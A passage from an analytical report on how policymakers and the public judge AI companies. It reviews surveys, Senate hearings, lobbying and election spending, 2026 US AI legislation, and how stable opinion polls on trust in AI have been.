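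For each of 13 kinds of disclosure, Smith and colleagues compared its importance, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the percentage of people who said their AI tool offered it. They left out people who didn't know. On average:

users: 82 − 47 = 35

policymakers: 83 − 60 = 23

Users and policymakers wanted disclosure about equally, but policymakers thought they were getting more of it. Forty-nine percent of policymakers said current practice met their needs very well, compared with 28 percent of users. One likely reason is that more policymakers know where to find this information. Sixty-eight percent of them knew of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, compared with 29 percent of users.

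One idea from Prissé and colleagues' experiment in Singapore is that people value explanations because they expect someone competent to check them. Policymakers are among the people best placed to do so, and half of the 56 in this sample seem fairly content with what companies already publish. But the sample was recruited mainly through personal contacts, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 13 points.

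### What British MPs find persuasive

Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) compares politicians, the public and the technology industry in Britain. Teneo sells communications advice, and the chief executive of that business writes in the foreword that it helps clients "make the arguments that change minds". For the study, the polling firm Yonder surveyed 102 members of parliament in January 2026, and FocalData surveyed 2,004 adults and 502 technology professionals in February.

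MPs chose the argument against AI that they thought would most persuade MPs. Members of the public chose the drawback of AI they considered most important. The technology professionals guessed which argument would most persuade each group. The table gives the percentage who chose each concern.

| Concern | MPs | Professionals' guess about MPs | Public | Professionals' guess about the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
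| Fraud and abuse | 31 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| Unpredictable harms | 29 | 23 | 24 | 16 |
| Loss of middle-income jobs | 17 | 19 | 15 | 23 |
| Damage to creative industries | 10 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Use of electricity and other resources | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Surveillance and bias | 5 | 17 | 11 | 20 |

The MPs' answers describe their colleagues' concerns, so an MP who worries most about lost jobs might still name fraud. The question therefore measures something close to a validity belief, an estimate of what others accept, and MPs can misjudge each other. With 102 respondents, the margin of error is about nine points, which is too large to tell which of the top two concerns ranks higher.

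Teneo emphasizes how poorly the industry guessed, but the result is less bad than it sounds. Fewer than 2 percent of the professionals got more than half of the six questions right. Five questions had six possible answers and one had five, so random guessing would get an average of 5 × 1/6 + 1/5, or about 1.03, right. The professionals averaged about 1.3. Teneo also counted only the most popular answer as correct. A professional who thought unpredictable harms would worry MPs most was marked wrong because about two more MPs had chosen fraud.

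However, the professionals did underestimate how much safety matters to both groups. Only 44 percent predicted that MPs would pick one of the two safety concerns, while MPs picked one about 60 percent of the time. For the public, 36 percent predicted a safety concern, while the public picked one about 47 percent of the time. This part of the finding holds up, even though the firm sells research on persuasion and benefits from showing that potential clients can't rely on instinct.

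Sixty-four percent of MPs thought that faster diagnosis and new treatments in the National Health Service would be the most persuasive benefit of AI to society. When they chose among six reassurances, 33 percent picked AI augmenting more jobs than it replaces and 25 percent picked human oversight of decisions. Only 10 percent picked the government's testing of advanced models before release, the reassurance most relevant to frontier developers. MPs could choose only one answer, so many may still value the testing.

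Teneo also ran an experiment on the public, randomly dividing the 2,004 adults into six groups of about 330. One group read nothing, and each of the others read a different argument for AI of about 130 to 140 words. Everyone then said whether they supported the increasing use of AI in the UK.

| What the group read | Support (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 |
| AI will make Britain a global success story | 48 |
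| AI can make everyone better off | 46 |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 56 |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52 |
| AI can be developed and used safely and responsibly | 45 |

The argument about public services raised support by 11 points, with a margin of error of nearly 8. An effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for five comparisons. But Teneo overstates this when it claims that only one argument really changed minds. The argument about everyday life raised support by 4 points less, and a difference that small between two groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

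The safety reassurance didn't raise support, although participants rated it as highly believable and relevant. This is a further sign that people can believe an assurance without becoming more supportive. The reassurance may have reminded participants of dangers as much as it calmed them.

None of this measures support for AI companies. None of the arguments mentioned a developer, and the people who liked the successful argument mostly wrote about the NHS and its waiting lists.

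### Company witnesses in the Senate

Officials who feel poorly informed about frontier AI can ask experts, but many of those experts run the companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed the six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach counts ten technology industry representatives among 16 witnesses, but also writes that 21 people testified. The industry therefore supplied either about half or five eighths of the witnesses, depending on which total is right.

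Some senators repeated the companies' claims with more confidence than the companies had shown. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do this. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed "curing cancer" among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Leach finds that companies and senators shared two other ideas. One is that AI's advance is inevitable. Blumenthal, for example, said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The other is that American companies build AI in line with American values.

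The companies were thus partly judging themselves, since the experts included the heads of the firms that the senators were deciding whether to restrain.

It is less clear that the companies gave the senators these ideas. Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, and the Nvidia executive whom Leach quotes using the same image did not speak until the third. The boldest promise, that human-level AI would be worth at least 14 quadrillion dollars, came from Stuart Russell, an academic who had signed a call to pause AI development. Leach, who is strongly critical of the industry, also classifies the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as partly an industry witness, though Bengio had signed the same call. The study shows that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways. Showing that one side persuaded the other would require evidence of what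 the senators thought beforehand.

### What officials do with comments from the public

Governments can also ask citizens directly for their views on AI. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied consultations in three countries and found that few people took part. The United States received 326 comments on AI models that anyone can download, Australia received 510 on responsible AI, and Colombia received 73 on its plan for adopting AI.

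Colombia's consultation lasted just over a week, and more than half of the respondents were academics. The ministry published its final plan six days after the deadline and said that citizens had improved it, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the structure and content had not changed from the draft. The US agency said it had listened to concerns but did not explain how they affected its report. Australia did more by holding a town hall and a series of roundtables, publishing a reply that matched concerns to measures, and setting up a temporary group of experts.

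Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, whose expert group answered submissions asking for specialised oversight. Officials may also have reason not to follow the comments closely. A few hundred self-selected commenters can raise points that officials had missed, but they are a poor guide to what the country wants. However, Aaronson and Moreno say that officials otherwise tend to rely on academics and business leaders with a stake in AI. When the comments also come mostly from insiders, ordinary people's views have to reach officials in other ways, chiefly through polls and elections.

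### Lobbying and election money

Companies can also reach policymakers by lobbying. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts 3,570 people who lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The 2025 group made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. Corporations or their trade groups were the clients in 82 percent of lobbyist-client pairings. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

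These numbers measure who has access, but not how much lobbying anyone did on AI. A lobbyist who mentioned data centres once in a year counts as much as one who worked only on AI. Tanglis and O’Grady say that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but a count of lobbyists can't establish that. Frontier developers also spend fairly little on lobbying themselves. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million and OpenAI $1.02 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company together spent $50.9 million in 2025.

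People and companies in the AI industry funded groups on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants a single national framework with light rules. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has received money from Anthropic, wants stricter oversight. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) put Anthropic's donation at $20 million, which the company had restricted to educating the public about AI policy. By September, Anthropic had given half of the $80 million raised by Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

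NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, though two of those races were still uncalled. Its record looks better mainly because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats.

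Leading the Future and Public First competed most directly in the Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but one race isn't enough to tell whether either group's spending changed the result.

Donors also can't count on the candidates they support to side with them on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Many OpenAI employees objected to the spending after the Manhattan race, and Brockman dropped a planned donation of another $25 million.

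### The law in late 2026

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision, favoured by the AI industry, that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A later attempt to attach a similar provision to a defence bill also failed.

The lopsided vote alone doesn't show what senators thought of AI companies, because they could have had quite different reasons for it. One might have distrusted the industry, another might have wanted to protect their state's powers, and a third might have accepted a bar on state laws if it had come with federal rules. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, told CNBC that there was "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". (To preempt state laws is to override them with federal law.) Support for preemption continued after the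 vote. A year later, Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, said that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do".

After Congress refused to curb state AI laws, President Trump tried to do so by executive order in December 2025. The order told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Governors and lawmakers of both parties objected (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By September 2026 the Justice Department had not brought the lawsuits threatened in the order, and state lawmakers had come to see the order as ineffective (PYMNTS, *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*).

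California, New York and Illinois now have safety laws for frontier developers. New York's law requires companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, which brought the law closer to California's. Leading the Future supported the weakened version and continued to oppose Bores, who had wanted the stronger version.

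Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft covering developers of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- Each company would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to build a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
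- Licensed independent auditors would check every six months whether the company followed its plan, with full access to its records, staff and systems.
- Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.
- States could not regulate how companies build AI models for three years, but could still regulate how people use them.

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The one on frontier developers, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced on 23 July and includes provisions on audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, eleven other bills from the package had cleared a House committee, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act had not yet had a hearing.

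The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws and would require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56, so they will need at least four Republican votes. The president could also veto the bill.

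### Voters, companies or officials' own judgement

Pressure from voters best explains why lawmakers became bolder in 2026. Jeremy Kudon, who leads an industry group, told Politico that lawmakers grew more interested as the polls turned against AI, according to PYMNTS. He had little reason to say so if it wasn't true. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, dropped an AI safety bill under pressure from the industry and the White House. After he defeated a state senator whom Leading the Future supported, he said he would revive it.

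The November results are weaker evidence of what voters wanted than many winners suggest. In NBC's exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But Democrats won widely, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) notes that national conditions strongly disfavoured Republicans, so many of these candidates might have won without mentioning AI. Some members of Congress believe they have a mandate to act against the companies, and that belief may matter more for lawmaking than whether they are right.

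Most Americans have wanted AI regulation for years, but Congress has passed no general law, so public opinion can't fully explain what policymakers do. Company influence helps explain the delay and the details of legislation. Blocking a bill is much easier than passing one because a determined opponent needs to succeed at only one stage. An industry can therefore fail to persuade the public and still get much of what it wants. The changes to New York's law are a similar example of industry influence, although Hochul may have had her own reasons for wanting the law to match California's.

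Yet Congress is slow even without lobbyists. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have gone to as many as eight committees if introduced as a single bill. The companies also disagree with each other. OpenAI's president and Anthropic are paying for opposing campaigns, so they can't both get their way. The provision that much of the industry wanted in 2025 lost by 98 votes.

Officials' own assessment is the hardest of the three to observe, but some evidence of it predates the public alarm and the election money. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, which ended in early 2022, 65 percent of state legislators already thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait, and the parties did not differ significantly. Most of the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so they had little to gain by pleasing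 voters or companies. Support for regulation among the officials still rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared. They may have formed their own judgment or been influenced by the same news as everyone else.

Officials also judge AI companies by their own values. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, and Trahan may both distrust the companies, but they evidently fear different things. Blackburn released a draft law in March 2026 that would require audits of high-risk AI for discrimination against political views, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Trahan wants audits of AI that improves itself.

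The record is consistent with many officials favouring some regulation early, voters making it safer to act, and companies slowing and weakening the result. Nobody can say how much each mattered, because no known survey asks officials whether they trust OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or whether these companies should hold the power they do. The legislators surveyed in 2021 ranked "private companies" as a group, and the British MPs rated arguments rather than companies. Lawmakers' public statements about a named company are a poor substitute, since voters and donors are listening. A confidential survey could ask legislators and their aides about each developer by name, after showing a random half of them what their own constituents think. If seeing the polling changed how they planned to vote but not which companies they trusted, that would be good evidence that they were following voters against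 their own judgement.

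## How stable these judgements are

Officials who follow their voters on AI risk those voters changing their minds before a law takes effect. The size of that risk depends on whether the officials need national opinion, the views of particular groups, or individuals' views to stay the same. The national average can hold steady while Republicans and Democrats, or the young and the old, move in opposite directions. A group's average can also hold steady while many of its members change their minds, if the changes roughly cancel out. Most polls measure only averages, but a company that hopes to win people back needs to know how easily individuals change their minds.

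### The 2018 baseline

In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that 44 percent had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to develop AI, and 41 percent had that much confidence in them to manage it. Only 26 percent had that much confidence in the federal government to manage it. Each respondent rated five organisations picked at random from a list of 15, so about 670 people rated each one, and the margin of error is roughly four points.

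Zhang and Dafoe also asked about OpenAI. They had to explain to respondents what it was because so few people knew it, and they grouped it with non-profit organisations. Facebook did worst, and more than four in ten respondents had no confidence in it to develop AI. Respondents also had less confidence in each big company to manage AI than in "tech companies" in general. In 2026, by contrast, Americans rated ChatGPT and Gemini well above "AI companies".

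The 44 percent from 2018 can't serve as the first point of a trend, because the question was worded differently in more recent polling. In February 2026, 8 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and another 25 percent had "some" (Pew Research Center, 2026). Zhang and Dafoe did not offer "some" as an answer, so the drop since 2018 could be anywhere from 11 to 36 points, depending on how the people who chose it would have answered the older question. They also asked about "tech companies" rather than "US companies". The 2018 survey does show that most Americans already lacked confidence in the industry before they had used a chatbot.

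### Pew's figures on companies and government

Pew measured the trend by asking the same question in August 2024 and February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans lost some confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while their confidence in companies stayed low. The table shows the percentage with little or no confidence, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Each party's figures include people who lean towards it.

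| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, to regulate AI | All | 62 | 67 | +5 |
| | Republicans | 70 | 61 | −9 |
| | Democrats | 54 | 74 | +20 |
| Companies, to develop and use AI | All | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| | Republicans | 60 | 53 | −7 |
| | Democrats | 59 | 65 | +6 |

Chance alone can make two polls differ, so the five-point rise needs checking. The 2024 survey had 5,410 respondents, according to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, and the 2026 survey had 5,119. For two separate random samples of that size, the margin of error for the change is:

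1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 5,410 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 5,119) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

Pew weights the answers to match the population, which makes the results less precise. Its published margin for each survey, 1.6 points, is up to a fifth larger than that of a simple random sample. Increasing the 1.8-point margin by a fifth gives about 2.2 points. The five-point rise is more than twice that, so Americans almost certainly lost confidence in the government. Pew drew both samples from the same standing panel, and if some people answered both times, the true margin is probably a little smaller.

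The 2026 sample included 2,297 Republicans and 2,618 Democrats. If the 2024 sample had similar numbers, the margin of error for a change within one party is about three points, and all four party changes in the table exceed it.

The national figure for companies didn't move because the parties cancelled each other out. Republicans made up 45 percent of adults in 2026 and Democrats 49 percent, so together they changed the average by:

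0.45 × (−7) + 0.49 × 6 = −0.2 points

The same calculation for government gives a rise of 5.8 points, close to the actual 5. Here the average did move, but it still hid a change among Democrats four times as large.

Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, which is the obvious reason Republicans gained confidence in the government and Democrats lost it. Opinions of companies moved the same way but less, and The Washington Times reported that the party gap on OpenAI's reputation also widened. If people judge AI companies partly by how close they seem to the president, the parties could swap positions under a Democratic president even if the companies changed nothing.

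Americans' overall confidence in the companies seems to have changed little, even as the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 to 49 percent (the question about use changed slightly). No answer to the question about companies became more or less common by more than two points.

### Gallup's figures and the young

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a yearly survey conducted with Bentley University. In 2026, 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Trust had risen gradually in the two years before the drop, and it remained above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Among Republicans, it fell from 41 to 35 percent in a year.

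Gallup's and Pew's results are compatible. Pew has only two readings, so a rise in 2025 followed by a fall in 2026 would look like no change. Gallup's question is also less specific to frontier developers, because "businesses" include banks and supermarkets that use AI. But opinions of AI products have worsened too. Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation* reports that seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust over a year and only Gemini gained.

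Whether opinion looks stable can depend on the years compared. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. Opinion appears almost unchanged between 2023 and 2026, but it appears to have turned sharply against AI if only 2025 and 2026 are compared.

Among adults under 30, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026, increasing even when the national figure was falling. Their trust in businesses fell from 30 to 20 percent in the last year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent.

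Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* has a longer series. The table shows the percentage of respondents who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 |

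Most of the national increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT appeared, and the figure has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. But since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among the youngest adults and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The survey question is about AI, not the companies developing it, so the answers are only indirect evidence about legitimacy.

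The people in a group also change over time. About a quarter of those who were 18 to 29 in 2023 had left that age group by 2026, and people who had been under 18 had replaced them. Party membership can change because of the judgements themselves. If a Republican who distrusts AI companies leaves the party over it, the remaining Republicans will look more confident in those companies even though nobody has changed their mind.

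### Following the same people

Two polls of different people can't show how many individuals changed their minds. Suppose 59 out of 100 people lack confidence in AI companies in both years. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps 82 people did, because the other 41 all lost confidence and 41 of the original 59 gained it. Only a panel study, which interviews the same people again, can narrow that range.

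Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of 1,241 people interviewed in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. Their expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed on average. The share expecting a negative effect fell by 1.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

Individual answers were also fairly stable. The correlation between people's expectations in the two interviews was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 would mean that the earlier answers did not help predict the later ones. The correlation for how often people said they used AI was similar, at 0.66. But the figure for expectations covers only 1,089 people, apparently because it leaves out those who were unsure in either interview, who presumably had the least settled views.

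The correlation between two interviews can fall below 1 even if everyone's views stay the same, because someone whose opinion hasn't changed may call AI's effect "somewhat negative" one day and "very negative" another. A third interview would help separate this noise from real change. Noise lowers the correlation between any two interviews by about the same amount, while real change usually lowers it more when the interviews are further apart.

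Views on data centres moved much more. In the full samples, opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, and strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 percent. Among people interviewed twice, opposition rose 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5, so a change in who took part can't explain the rise. This is a net figure, and it would be the same whether 12.5 percent joined the opposition and nobody left, or 20 percent joined and 7.5 percent left. Expectations of AI barely changed over the same months, so people can evidently turn against data centres without thinking worse of AI.

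Annenberg didn't ask about trust in companies, and no known panel study has followed the same people's trust in a named frontier developer. The closest evidence on what might keep such views steady comes from Europe, where *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six countries in three waves. It separated lasting differences between people from changes within each person. People with consistently more political trust, especially in the European Union, had more positive attitudes to AI and fewer negative ones. If trust in institutions shapes people's views of AI, those views should not change with every news story. But another difference between people, such as general optimism, could explain both their trust and their attitudes to AI.

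### What 45 minutes of discussion can change

*Legitimacy Judgment Formation as Deliberation* reports two Swiss experiments in which researchers tried to change participants' opinions, rather than only record them as polls do. The researchers chose corporate tax avoidance as the subject partly because they expected few participants to have firm opinions about it.

In the first experiment, in January 2017, 293 people, nearly all of them students, read balanced material about tax avoidance and the "Big Four" accounting firms that advise companies on it. They rated the legitimacy of the firms and the practice. Most of them then discussed the subject for 45 minutes in groups of seven and rated both again. Each group was randomly assigned to meet alone, with an employee of a Big Four firm, with a member of a critical campaign group, or with both.

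Ratings tended to rise after a discussion with the firm's employee and fall after one with the critic. The employees improved opinions of the firms more than opinions of tax avoidance, while the critics lowered opinions of tax avoidance more than opinions of the firms. Groups that met without an expert also came to think worse of the firms, and their participants moved towards what they believed the others thought.

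When both experts attended, 40 of the 70 participants found the critic more convincing, 18 preferred the firm's employee and 12 rated them equally. People's judgements moved towards the side they found more convincing. This result is less certain than the others because participants sorted themselves into these groups. Participants on the political right were more likely to prefer the firm's employee. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for politics and earlier opinions, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

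A few participants waited for 45 minutes instead of joining a discussion, and their ratings showed no significant change. Since 280 of the 293 participants joined discussions, only about 13 could have waited, which is too few to detect a modest change. Groups with different experts moved in different directions, which is better evidence that discussion mattered.

In the second experiment, in 2018, 472 people watched recordings of these discussions on YouTube. The recordings had similar effects to the live discussions. Some participants also saw 18 viewer comments under the video, either all favourable to the firms and tax avoidance or all hostile. Comments that contradicted the speaker reversed the speaker's effect, yet participants rated the comments as the least important influence on their opinions. Real comment sections are usually more mixed, so their effect is probably smaller.

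A follow-up survey a week after the first experiment found the same pattern, but not everyone responded and some of the effects were no longer statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the changes lasted a week. Teneo found that short arguments changed British support for AI, but measured support only immediately after people read them. The experiments suggest that opinions of a little-known AI company, such as Anthropic, could change quickly. They are weaker evidence about opinions of "AI companies", which many people already hold. The difference between opinions of a firm and opinions of a practice may also apply to AI, so a good spokesperson could improve a developer's image without making people any happier about the race to build more powerful AI.

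### Polls before and after an event

A sudden, well-publicised event can show how much opinion shifts outside the laboratory, if pollsters asked the same question shortly before and after it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon looks like a good case because it has clear dates. The company lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February 2026 for refusing to lift its safeguards. On 5 March the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, which could force other government contractors to stop using Claude, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

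Pollsters asked about the dispute before and after these dates. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults on 25 February. After the Pentagon's declaration, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* found that nearly half of voters sided with Anthropic over Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. These polls can't show whether opinion changed, because they surveyed different populations (adults and voters) and asked different questions. Without a comparable earlier poll, nobody can tell whether the dispute won Anthropic new supporters or revealed those it already had.

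People's actions are easier to date. Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded app in the United States on 28 February, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI had just signed its own deal with the Pentagon, and Semafor's *Anthropic’s popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) describes a surge in people removing ChatGPT. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* reports that removals rose 295 percent that day, to about four times the usual number.

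IBTimes UK compares this increase with an "average daily churn of 9 per cent". The 9 percent is probably the usual daily change in removals, because if 9 percent of users removed the app on a normal day, ChatGPT would lose most of its users within two weeks. Without the number of removals, the increase doesn't show what share of users left. Downloads and removals also record only the people who felt strongly enough to act, or were curious enough to try Claude. In the week before the contract ended, 44 percent of Americans used ChatGPT and 6 percent used Claude, so fairly few people could change the ranking.

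Morning Consult could do better with data it already collects. Laughlin explains that it asks about trust in AI brands every day, with between 700 and 5,000 interviews a month for each brand in each country. If 17 percent of adults trusted Anthropic in the week before the dispute, a comparison with the week after could detect a change of at least about 3 points with 5,000 interviews a month, or at least about 8 points with 700.

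Such a comparison would also need a company outside the dispute, because other news can change trust in the same week. OpenAI would be a poor choice, since the dispute affected it too. If trust in Anthropic rose by four points and trust in an uninvolved developer rose by one, the dispute would be a plausible cause of the other three. No known poll has made this comparison for the Pentagon dispute or for the security incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed later in the year.

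### Genetically modified food, vaccines and nuclear power

People have lost confidence in technologies before, sometimes over decades and sometimes after one disaster. An opinion article in IPS Journal gives three examples as a warning to AI companies. The share of Americans who believed genetically modified food was safe fell to 37 percent by 2014 and 27 percent by 2020. The share who called vaccination "extremely important" fell from 64 percent in 2001 to 40 percent in 2024. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, public opposition led Germany to close its nuclear plants.

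The vaccine figures are the best evidence that confidence can decline for a long time, though they exaggerate how many people turned against vaccination, because some who stopped answering "extremely important" may have moved to a milder form of support. The figures on modified food are comparable only if both polls treated undecided people in the same way. Neither decline can be used to forecast confidence in AI companies, because both began from a high level of confidence that these companies never had. Zhang and Dafoe found no majority with confidence in technology companies even in 2018.

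Expert opinion was also different for genetically modified food. About 88 percent of scientists in one survey considered it safe, so the public was moving away from expert opinion. With AI, many experts and even the heads of the companies warn of serious danger. People who grow more worried after listening to them are following experts, so information campaigns that might reassure someone about a vaccine would not obviously reassure them.

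Nuclear power is the closest parallel, because a single accident could endanger people who never chose the technology. In Germany, opposition to it predated the Fukushima disaster. Germany closed its reactors afterwards, but it had already passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had extended the plants' lives only the year before the disaster. France had no such law and kept its reactors. A shock seems to have the most effect when opponents are already organised and have a policy ready. AI has organised opponents and draft laws, but it also has hundreds of millions of users who would notice at once if it were gone, whereas few people can tell which power station supplies their electricity.

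According to the article, people who can't assess a technology judge the institutions in charge of it. This explanation of distrust applies to AI better than the article's examples do. It agrees with what Koivula and colleagues found in Europe, and it suggests that government actions could reduce trust in AI companies.

### Unformed opinion or settled distrust

Researchers who study the polls disagree about how firm these opinions are. ITIF's memo describes "a public still forming its views". In its February survey, 56 percent had heard little or nothing about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and 25 percent weren't sure whom to trust with decisions about AI. Laughlin also thinks opinions of AI companies have not hardened. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, found mixed evidence on whether people feel more positive or negative about AI and how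 this is changing.

Some evidence also suggests that distrust has hardened. Respondents to Pew surveys 18 months apart gave almost the same answers about companies, and the share who weren't sure fell from 8 to 6 percent. Some of the strongest negative answers have become more common. The share of Americans with no confidence at all in the government to regulate AI rose from 21 to 26 percent, which accounts for the whole increase in distrust of government. Far more young adults also now have no trust at all in businesses that use AI.

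Opinions of the AI industry may be settled while opinions of individual companies are still forming. Most Americans have an opinion of AI companies in general, and it is usually negative. Few have an opinion of Anthropic, so its reputation could still change a great deal. A settled opinion of the industry may also shape people's first impression of a company they have just heard of.

Most people's distrust has lasted but could still change in either direction, so "hardened" is too strong a word for it. A hardened opinion is not only settled but also resists new evidence. A steady average doesn't prove that resistance, because people who are easily swayed will also give steady answers if the news contains much the same mix of good and bad every year. Some opinions have also moved too fast to look hardened. Gallup's figures on harm fell by nine points and then rose by eight, and Democrats'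 distrust of the government on AI grew by 20 points in 18 months.

Average opinion could also change without anyone changing their mind, as younger generations replace older ones. Adults under 30 are more negative than the country as a whole on Gallup's questions, so distrust will grow if they keep their views as they age. But on Pew's question about concern, people 65 and over are at least as worried as the young, so generational replacement would make little difference.
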